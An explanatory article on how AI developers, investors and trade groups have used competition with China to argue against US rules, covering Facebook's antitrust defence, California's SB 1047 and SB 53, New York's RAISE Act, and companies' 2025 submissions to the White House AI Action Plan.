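# How AI developers use competition with China to argue against regulation

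## What is the China argument, and where did it come from?

The China argument is the claim that the United States should reject, weaken or override rules on artificial intelligence (AI) developers because those rules would help China overtake the United States. US technology companies, investors and trade groups have made this claim to lawmakers since about 2018, first against privacy and antitrust proposals and later against AI safety bills. The strictest rules in those bills would apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. But some of these companies ask for safety rules and cite China as a reason to limit chip sales.

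The China argument is the use of the "AI race" with China to oppose rules on AI developers. It is narrower than talk of the race in general, which people also invoke to ask for Pentagon contracts, research money and new data centers. A person can believe in the race and still want more regulation. Some of the best-known early appeals to the race were actually requests for money.

### The argument in four steps

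Speakers rarely set the argument out in full. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Being ahead of China in AI matters for the security of the United States.
2. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
3. The rule would not slow Chinese developers.
4. The lost speed would cost more security than the rule would gain, so the rule should go.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Someone might agree that the lead matters but doubt that a particular rule would cause much delay, for instance because it requires tests that the companies already run. Someone else might accept that the rule would cause a delay but point out that China regulates its own AI companies, or that Chinese developers learn from American models, so slowing American developers slows them too. The fourth step is the hardest to support because it requires estimating how much time would be lost and how much that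 would harm security, then comparing the result with an estimate of the harm the rule would prevent. Some of the harm prevented may also be to security, such as the theft of a model or its use in a cyberattack.

So the argument has to be assessed separately for each rule. A ban on training large models and a duty to publish a safety plan would both cause some delay, but the argument could be sound against the ban and still fail against the duty. It is strongest if the American lead is short and whoever leads at the critical moment gains a lasting military advantage, because avoiding a delay of even a few weeks could then matter more than having a good rule.

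### Two meanings of "winning"

People who say that America must win often mean different things. Some mean building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, before China does. Others mean getting the world to build on American chips and models, which officials and companies call "diffusion".

The two meanings lead to opposite policies on chip exports. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this policy partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. If that belief is right, it makes sense to deny a rival the hardware. Transformer, an AI policy publication, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which supports the controls.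 By the article's own chronology, worry about AGI spread among senior officials mainly after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls, so it probably explains the later tightening better than the first decision.

David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser under President Trump, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, which implies that American companies should sell chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a commercial interest in such sales and has called export controls "misguided".

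How much a rule would set developers back also depends on which race the speaker means. If the race is to build AGI, the time until the next, stronger model matters, and a required pause before training could be a large setback. If the race is for worldwide adoption, price, availability and foreign buyers' trust matter. A safety test might lose some sales by delaying a release, or win some by reassuring customers. If the speaker never says which race is on, the first and fourth steps of the argument are too vague to check.

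### How the United States makes rules for AI

A federal law must pass both the House and the Senate, normally needs the president's signature, and applies across the country. Each state can also pass laws on business done within its borders, without asking Congress. Because the large developers sell everywhere, and many have their headquarters in California, one state's law can shape how a company works nationwide. So companies that face little prospect of a strict federal law still spend heavily on fights over state laws.

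Congress can take that power away through preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can pass a statute barring states from regulating a given matter. Courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. When Congress preempts state rules, it can replace them with a single federal standard or remove them without giving companies any new federal duty.

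Presidents can act faster through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. An order needs no vote, but it must rest on powers the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. It generally cannot cancel a state law by itself. The next president can also revoke it, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

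Export controls are federal rules that require a license to send certain goods or technology abroad, or block the sale outright. The Commerce Department runs most of them under authority Congress has granted, so an administration can tighten or loosen them without a new law. They mainly restrict companies that sell chips and chipmaking tools. An AI developer that buys chips in the United States loses nothing directly when its Chinese rivals cannot get them, which helps explain why it can ask for export controls while opposing other AI regulation.

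### Beijing's plan and the first pitches, 2017

American fears of losing an AI race took shape in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), according to the English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (*Full Translation*, 2017). It called AI a strategic technology, tied it to national security and defense, and wanted military and civilian researchers to share results. Americans could read the plan as explicit evidence that Beijing saw AI as a contest between states.

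People in Washington made less use of other passages in the plan. The State Council acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also planned for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems. Those passages do not establish how strictly China went on to regulate, but they show that the document Americans cite as evidence of a race also stated an intention to regulate Chinese AI developers.

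That same year, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, according to a New Yorker report described by Transformer. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", though this doesn't establish what Altman himself believed. The episode is an early case of a developer citing a Chinese threat to seek government funding rather than to oppose regulation.

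### Facebook, antitrust and privacy, 2018 to 2022

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a mild version of the China argument against regulation on 10 April 2018. He was testifying to two Senate committees after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Zuckerberg offered three principles: plain explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. He gave face recognition as an example of the third, saying American companies had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who operate under different rules.

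A single sentence contains both the second and third steps, that the rule slows Americans and that the Chinese do not have it. Later accounts tend to leave out the other half of what he said, that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features like face recognition. He was asking for a balance and did not reject any particular bill.

His private notes, which a news photographer captured during a break, were blunter. Under the question of breaking up Facebook, they read: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Barr reported in *Facebook's China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg's Hearing Notes* that this was an answer for use if a senator asked, so it is good evidence of what the company had prepared, but it is not testimony. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* noted that the argument was at odds with his earlier conduct, since he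 had spent years courting Beijing to get Facebook into China. Quartz also observed that China already had three billion-dollar face recognition companies while the United States had none, and attributed this largely to the Chinese government's backing, which no American consent rule had caused.

Over the next four years, the prepared answer became standard. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) is the main record of this. The institute is a research group that favors stronger regulation of large technology companies and calls the argument cynical, but its examples are specific enough to judge without sharing that view. For example, in 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the size of American companies should also consider the Chinese ones, because "these companies are not going to be broken up".

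In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security dangers of the antitrust bills then before Congress. Two of its objections closely follow the four-step form. The association argued that the bills would restrict mergers and acquisitions by large American platforms while leaving foreign rivals free to buy any company they liked. It also objected that a bill requiring platforms to share data and work with competing services might hand data to foreign entities. This objection is different because it concerns a security flaw in the bill itself, and would need an answer even if China were far behind.

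Former senior security officials then sent a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The ties do not make the letter wrong, but they mean lawmakers were hearing from the same interest twice. A year later, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the argument in the privacy debate, warning that a proposed national privacy law could hurt American companies during a "global race with China" in AI.

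In its July 2021 executive order on competition, the Biden administration rejected this reasoning, saying the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Beijing was also taking antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened any claim that only American companies faced such treatment. None of the antitrust or privacy bills became law. Their many opponents had a range of reasons, and AI Now Institute offers no way to separate the effect of the China argument from the rest.

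### From Schmidt's commission to Andreessen's essay, 2021 to 2023

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave official standing to the claim that the American lead in AI matters for security. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its 2021 final report, which Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes, the commission warned that without action the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade. The commissioners wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

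This was mostly a plan for the government to do more. The commissioners called the concentration of the AI industry in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness, nearly the opposite of what the trade association would argue that September. The call for lighter regulation came later. In October 2021 Schmidt founded a privately funded successor with the same leadership, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which in 2022 recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. The AI Now Institute complained, fairly, that the group never made clear what those approaches were.

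ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made lawmakers want to regulate AI itself, and Marc Andreessen adapted the China argument to AI. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in technology companies. In June 2023 he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he said was prompted by a "hysterical freakout" in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Most of the essay is a reply to warnings about AI. He dismissed the idea that AI might kill people of its own accord. He granted that criminals would misuse AI, but his remedy was to build more AI for defense.

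The risk he did take seriously, and ranked above all others, was that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China's rulers see AI as a means of controlling their population and intend to spread that model abroad. He concluded that companies, scientists and governments should drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", a line Fortune (2023) highlighted the same day. Ranking a Chinese victory above every other risk settles the fourth step before anyone has looked at a particular rule, because whatever harm the rule might prevent is assumed to be smaller.

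Andreessen also spoke openly about the argument's effect on officials. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports his account, on Joe Rogan's podcast that July, of having two conversations about AI with the same person in Washington. The first is about a government that hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. In the second, after he brings up China, the official says that American companies need to succeed and that "we need to beat the Chinese". He named no official or bill, so the story is weak evidence that anyone changed a vote, but it is better evidence of why an investor who opposed AI rules would keep bringing up China.

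## How was the argument used against state AI safety bills?

Andreessen's 2023 essay attacked AI regulation in general. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols for the most expensive AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several trade groups opposed it, many of them in long letters, but the letters contained little about China. Two of the main opponents mentioned China briefly, most of the trade groups did not mention it, and neither did Governor Gavin Newsom when he vetoed the bill. OpenAI made the argument about competition with China much more directly a year later, while California was considering a milder bill.

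### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered only two kinds of AI model. The first was any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The second was any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of a late version of the bill in a database of AI laws, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds starting in 2027, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

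Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

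Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

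The China argument depends on how much these duties would have slowed a developer. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, said most companies were already doing safety tests to comply with President Biden's executive order (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). If so, requiring the tests would have added little delay. The delay from the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk is harder to estimate, because a cautious company might have held a model back while its lawyers determined what "unreasonable" meant.

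### Andreessen Horowitz: the "worst time" for new burdens

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned harder against the bill than almost anyone. It came closest to the full China argument on 19 June 2024, when it published an interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that "adversarial countries" were not slowing their own innovation and that the bill was almost "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Midha made the second and third steps of the argument, that the rule slows Americans and that their rivals carry on. But he didn't name China or estimate the delay, and most of the interview is about startups, legal liability and open-source software.

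Andreessen Horowitz (2024) mentioned China twice in the main text of its 14-page formal letter to Wiener, dated 2 August 2024. In the introduction, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, citing a New York Times article from the previous week. It argued that, given AI's importance to the economy and national security, this was "the worst time" to add unproven burdens. Much later in the letter, it warned that California might lose developers to other states and countries, "including China".

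The warning that developers would leave for China is weak, because the firm gave no example of an American developer moving there. Its examples were Apple, HP and Tesla moving or expanding to places such as Texas and North Carolina, and Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union.

The point about timing is better, because any given delay does matter more when the lead is small. But it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have caused much delay. The firm relied on its other claims about the bill for that, and some of them were wrong or doubtful. For instance, to show how quickly the bill would spread to startups, it counted existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the threshold for training a new one was more than three times higher.

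The firm also claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for dangerous purposes. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to the firm's campaign, disputes this. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty, and legislators later lowered the standard to "reasonable care".

The letter lists seven objections under separate headings, covering startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. None is about China. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Some of these arguments fit poorly with the appeal to national security. For example, the firm complained that the certification rules would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech", but large companies train most of the leading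 American models, so a rule that favored them would not obviously help China catch up.

### OpenAI's letter and Altman's op-ed

A few weeks before OpenAI opposed the bill, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the race in much starker terms. In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, he wrote that the choice was between a "democratic" AI led by the United States and its allies and an "authoritarian" one, with "no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the American lead was far from guaranteed.

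Altman's op-ed used competition with China mainly as a reason for government support, as older appeals had. It did not ask for less safety regulation. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wanted better protection against the theft of models, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions for AI. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as one model for these institutions. In an interview with Axios, he asked state governments to do more about data centers, power, water and manufacturing.

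In a letter to California state senator Scott Wiener opposing his AI safety bill, SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and American competitiveness. The letter was dated 21 August and signed by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. OpenAI also argued that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It mentioned China once, writing that clear federal rules would help the country "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China".

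Read literally, that sentence supports regulation, because it presents federal rules as a source of strength against China. It counts against SB 1047 only when combined with OpenAI's other claim, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI never said that Chinese developers would escape the bill's requirements, or that the bill would let China overtake the United States.

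OpenAI endorsed federal bills as an alternative to SB 1047, but as OpenAI described them, none would have imposed similar duties. They would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and funded AI education. OpenAI also pointed to voluntary commitments and to Biden's executive order. Hendrycks had warned in July that a future administration could rescind the order, and President Trump did so six months later.

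### The trade groups, Meta and members of Congress

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not use the China argument against SB 1047, although one of its vice presidents had used it against a national privacy bill in 2022. In its letter of 22 August, the Chamber called SB 1047 premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and worried about small businesses that build on open-source models (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Eight other groups, including Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, sent Newsom a joint letter that month that also left out China (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024). They cited Europe as a warning, saying it had stifled its own technology sector with regulation, and dismissed the catastrophic harms the bill targeted as theoretical.

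Other groups appealed to international competition without naming a rival. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), dated 6 August, warns about "America's global leadership in AI", but most of it is about jobs, tax revenue and startups. Two technology associations, SIIA and CTA, went further in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) on 30 August, claiming that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" and push users toward "less safe foreign models". This is close to the China argument and includes a mechanism, customers switching to foreign suppliers, but the associations gave no evidence that customers would switch or that foreign models were less safe.

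Press accounts of the large companies' letters mention domestic concerns. Meta told Wiener that the bill would hold developers to standards that did not yet exist and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes a letter in which Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and another in which the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that vague language could "kill California tech". State legislators may have found the threat of losing jobs and tax revenue to another state more persuasive than the threat of losing to China.

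Members of Congress had more reason to think about China, and two of them eventually brought it up. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), refers to "U.S. competitiveness in AI" but not to China. She mainly objected that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what others did with them. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they, too, emphasized the effect on open-source software.

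Four days later Lofgren and another signatory, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly. Near the end of the letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said that the United States led China in AI but the lead was "by no means guaranteed", so legislators should take great care not to damage innovation. Their letter links the Chinese threat to the need for restraint more directly than the other letters do, but they were adding to a case they had already made on other grounds. By then China was a familiar part of the public debate, and Goldman's July article had described letting China take the lead as one of the opponents' standard warnings.

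### Wiener's replies and the defense officials

Wiener answered OpenAI the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". That is a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks. But it had not claimed that the required tests were unreasonable or impossible, and Wiener noted that it had already promised repeatedly to do such tests. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would. He said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

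Wiener also replied to the threat that companies would leave, arguing that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that developers could escape the bill by moving out of state. On Wiener's reading, the bill would also have covered Chinese developers that did business in California, although enforcing it against a company with no American staff or assets would have been much harder.

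Wiener argued that testing models for catastrophic uses could only strengthen national security. He had the support of Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In a statement quoted by Payment Expert (2024), Shanahan said the bill dealt with the most dangerous near-term risks to society and national security in "practical and feasible ways". The two endorsements show that people with long experience of military threats could see the bill as a security measure in its own right. They don't settle whether it would strengthen security, and neither man estimated how much it would slow American developers.

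Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for adding safeguards as a developer's models become more capable. Goldman suggested that the company might also fear limits on its own work. Anthropic then helped Wiener revise the bill, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists the company with Elon Musk among the bill's cautious supporters. Anthropic shared its rivals' commercial interest in a lighter law and had the same Chinese competitors, but Amodei's stated objection was about timing.

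### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the final Senate vote was 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention China. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did share the industry's concern about innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

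Newsom sided with Wiener on OpenAI's central point. He said he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Nothing Newsom published suggests that fear of China decided the matter, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument works. His veto message may leave out private reasons, however, and Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely.

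In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom was inconsistent in faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said the veto left the developers of the most powerful models with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, but SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they had it, according to a July analysis for the California State Assembly.

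Legislators weakened the bill further before the final vote. According to a September analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. They also gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue lighter reporting requirements.

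OpenAI invoked competition with China much more directly in this fight. In March 2025 it had asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws (Fortune, 2025). On 12 August it published a summary of a letter to Newsom, without naming SB 53. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Chinese AI companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would "actually benefit from patchwork regulations" that slowed their American competitors. The company compared the situation to the Space Race, asking readers to imagine that California's aerospace and technology industries had faced different transistor rules in every state.

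This argument adds a step missing from the 2024 letter, that Chinese developers would avoid the rules. It still applies more to inconsistent rules than to safety rules in general. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI had done. If the company could accept the European code, the burden it complained of came largely from duplication. Letting one set of safety commitments count everywhere would reduce that burden without giving China any advantage.

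Among other developers, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta gave it qualified support, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, became a target of industry-funded election spending. The similarity of the two laws weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for these two states. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California has less to do to comply in New York, so there is less delay for China to exploit.

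### The documents compared

The table lists the main documents by date. It includes Altman's op-ed because OpenAI relied on it, though he did not write it to oppose the bill.

| Document | Date | Demand | Wording on China | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with Midha | 19 June 2024 | Defeat SB 1047 | Not named; "adversarial countries" | Startups, liability, open source |
| Altman's op-ed, as reported by Axios and Ma | 25 July 2024 | US-led coalition, infrastructure, clear export rules | China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Authoritarian misuse of AI, theft of models |
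| Andreessen Horowitz to Wiener | 2 August 2024 | Reconsider SB 1047 | Chinese firms "rapidly catching up"; developers may leave for countries "including China" | Startups, penalties, vagueness, open source, constitutional limits |
| NVCA to the Assembly Appropriations Committee | 6 August 2024 | Change course on SB 1047 | None; "America's global leadership in AI" | Jobs, tax revenue, patchwork |
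| Lofgren to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats | 7 August 2024 | Put the bill aside for study | None; "U.S. competitiveness in AI" | Immature safety science, open source |
| Meta to Wiener, as reported by the Washington Examiner | Summer 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | None in the reported passages | Missing standards, open source |
| Lofgren and Eshoo to the Assembly speaker | 19 August 2024 | Do not pass SB 1047 | The US leads China, but the lead is "by no means guaranteed" | Weak evidence, open source, federal role |
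| OpenAI to Wiener | 21 August 2024 | Leave frontier models to federal regulation | Federal rules help against "countries like China" | Federal expertise, patchwork, companies leaving |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce to Newsom | 22 August 2024 | Veto SB 1047 | None | Prematurity, duplication, small business |
| SIIA and CTA to Newsom | 30 August 2024 | Veto SB 1047 | Not named; "less safe foreign models" | Missing standards, liability, federal role |
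| Joint letter to Newsom, published by NetChoice | August 2024 | Veto SB 1047 | None; Europe is the warning | Theoretical harms, compliance costs |
| OpenAI on its letter to Newsom | 12 August 2025 | Accept federal or EU commitments as compliance | Chinese firms "will actually benefit from patchwork regulations" | Duplication, smaller developers |

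## What did companies ask for in their 2025 submissions to the White House?

In February 2025, four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, the new administration's AI strategy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several trade groups complained about differing state AI laws, and most wanted the federal government to override them. OpenAI and Meta tied their requests closely to China. Both cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had caught Wall Street's attention in January because it was reportedly so cheap to train. Google hardly mentioned China. Many of the main requests predated R1.

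### The request for comments

The AI Action Plan began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, requested comments on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 of them on its web page *Comments Received in Response to*. People could write about almost any topic, including chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Seeks Input from Public on National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

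OSTP asked for ideas for sustaining "America's AI dominance" and for making sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies. While the comment period was open, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. So companies knew before the deadline, from both the request and the speech, that the administration would welcome requests for lighter rules.

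### OpenAI and "regulatory arbitrage"

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's 15-page submission on 13 March. He wrote that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing", and cited R1 as evidence, though he rated it as at best equal to several American models.

Lehane then listed China's strategic advantages. Some are unrelated to American law, such as an authoritarian state's ability to quickly marshal money, energy and talent, and China's ability to push its AI systems on countries that want its infrastructure loans. But he also claimed that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states.

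Regulatory arbitrage usually means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest. Lehane meant that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American companies carry most of the burden. OpenAI repeated the point in its August letter to Newsom.

The difference in enforcement is real, but how much it matters depends on what a particular law costs to obey, and Lehane did not estimate that for any law. He asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but that count is a poor measure of the burden on developers. The bills were only proposals, and IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out that some of them would not have required anything of private companies.

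In return for relief, OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. They would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

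It is unclear how much relief OpenAI wanted. Lehane began by asking for relief from all 781 bills, but his specific request covered only rules about the security of frontier models. He also acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so the White House could do no more than support it.

The government would have gained little from this trade. Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already agreed to similar testing under President Biden.

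The preemption proposal also puzzled some people who generally favored light regulation. Dean Ball of the libertarian Mercatus Center told The Verge that it "confuses me a little bit", in an article that thevergetoday.pages.dev (2025) reproduces. The article also includes the objection that OpenAI offered no national framework to replace the state laws, but in the reporter's words, not Ball's.

The objection is strong. If the problem is fifty different sets of rules, a single federal testing requirement would solve it. Removing the state rules and making federal testing voluntary would also solve it, but nobody would then be obliged to prevent the harms that the state rules addressed. To answer the objection, OpenAI needed to explain why competition with China justified voluntary testing over a federal requirement, and it did not.

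### China's role in the other proposals

Preemption was the first of OpenAI's five proposals, and Lehane connected every one of them to China.

On exports, he wanted to keep the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips. He proposed moving many more countries into the top tier and removing their limits. China would remain in the bottom tier, and the United States would seek a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips. OpenAI stood to gain foreign customers from a larger top tier.

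On infrastructure, Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States didn't move fast. He asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centers. He also suggested a national security waiver from federal environmental review, extending the China argument to a rule that isn't about AI.

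OpenAI cited China in support of its proposal on government use of AI only in the cover letter, where Chris Lehane wrote that Beijing had ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military. The proposal itself is mostly about slow federal approvals. Lehane complained that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector.

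These three proposals are mostly requests for money, customers or access to markets, like Altman's in 2017. The remaining proposal, on copyright, contains the full argument that competition with China is a reason not to regulate.

### The copyright version

American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Newspapers and authors were already suing AI companies over whether training a model on their work qualifies. OpenAI wanted the government to protect training as fair use, and Lehane called this a matter of national security. He argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever the law said, and that if American developers could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". He called China's advantage "copyright arbitrage".

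The argument about training data is in one way better than the one about state laws. American courts have little control over what a developer trains on in China, while California can at least try to enforce a safety law against a Chinese company that does business there. If American developers really lost access to most of their training data, it could set them back severely.

AI companies might still be able to use copyrighted data if they paid for it. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to license data. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licenses "just as every other industry does". News/Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' group, also asked for voluntary licensing.

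The best reply to the critics comes from Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which defends fair use without mentioning China. Google identified a source of delay, describing negotiations with data owners as "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy". But neither company estimated how long the delay would be or what licenses would cost, so it's hard to know whether licensing would threaten the American lead or mainly reduce the companies' profits.

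News/Media Alliance also cited press reports that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. If DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's models, some of what American developers gain from free training data would pass to their Chinese competitors.

### Were the requests older than DeepSeek?

Platformer reported that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known. The reporter discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, which competes with both companies, but earlier documents support the claim.

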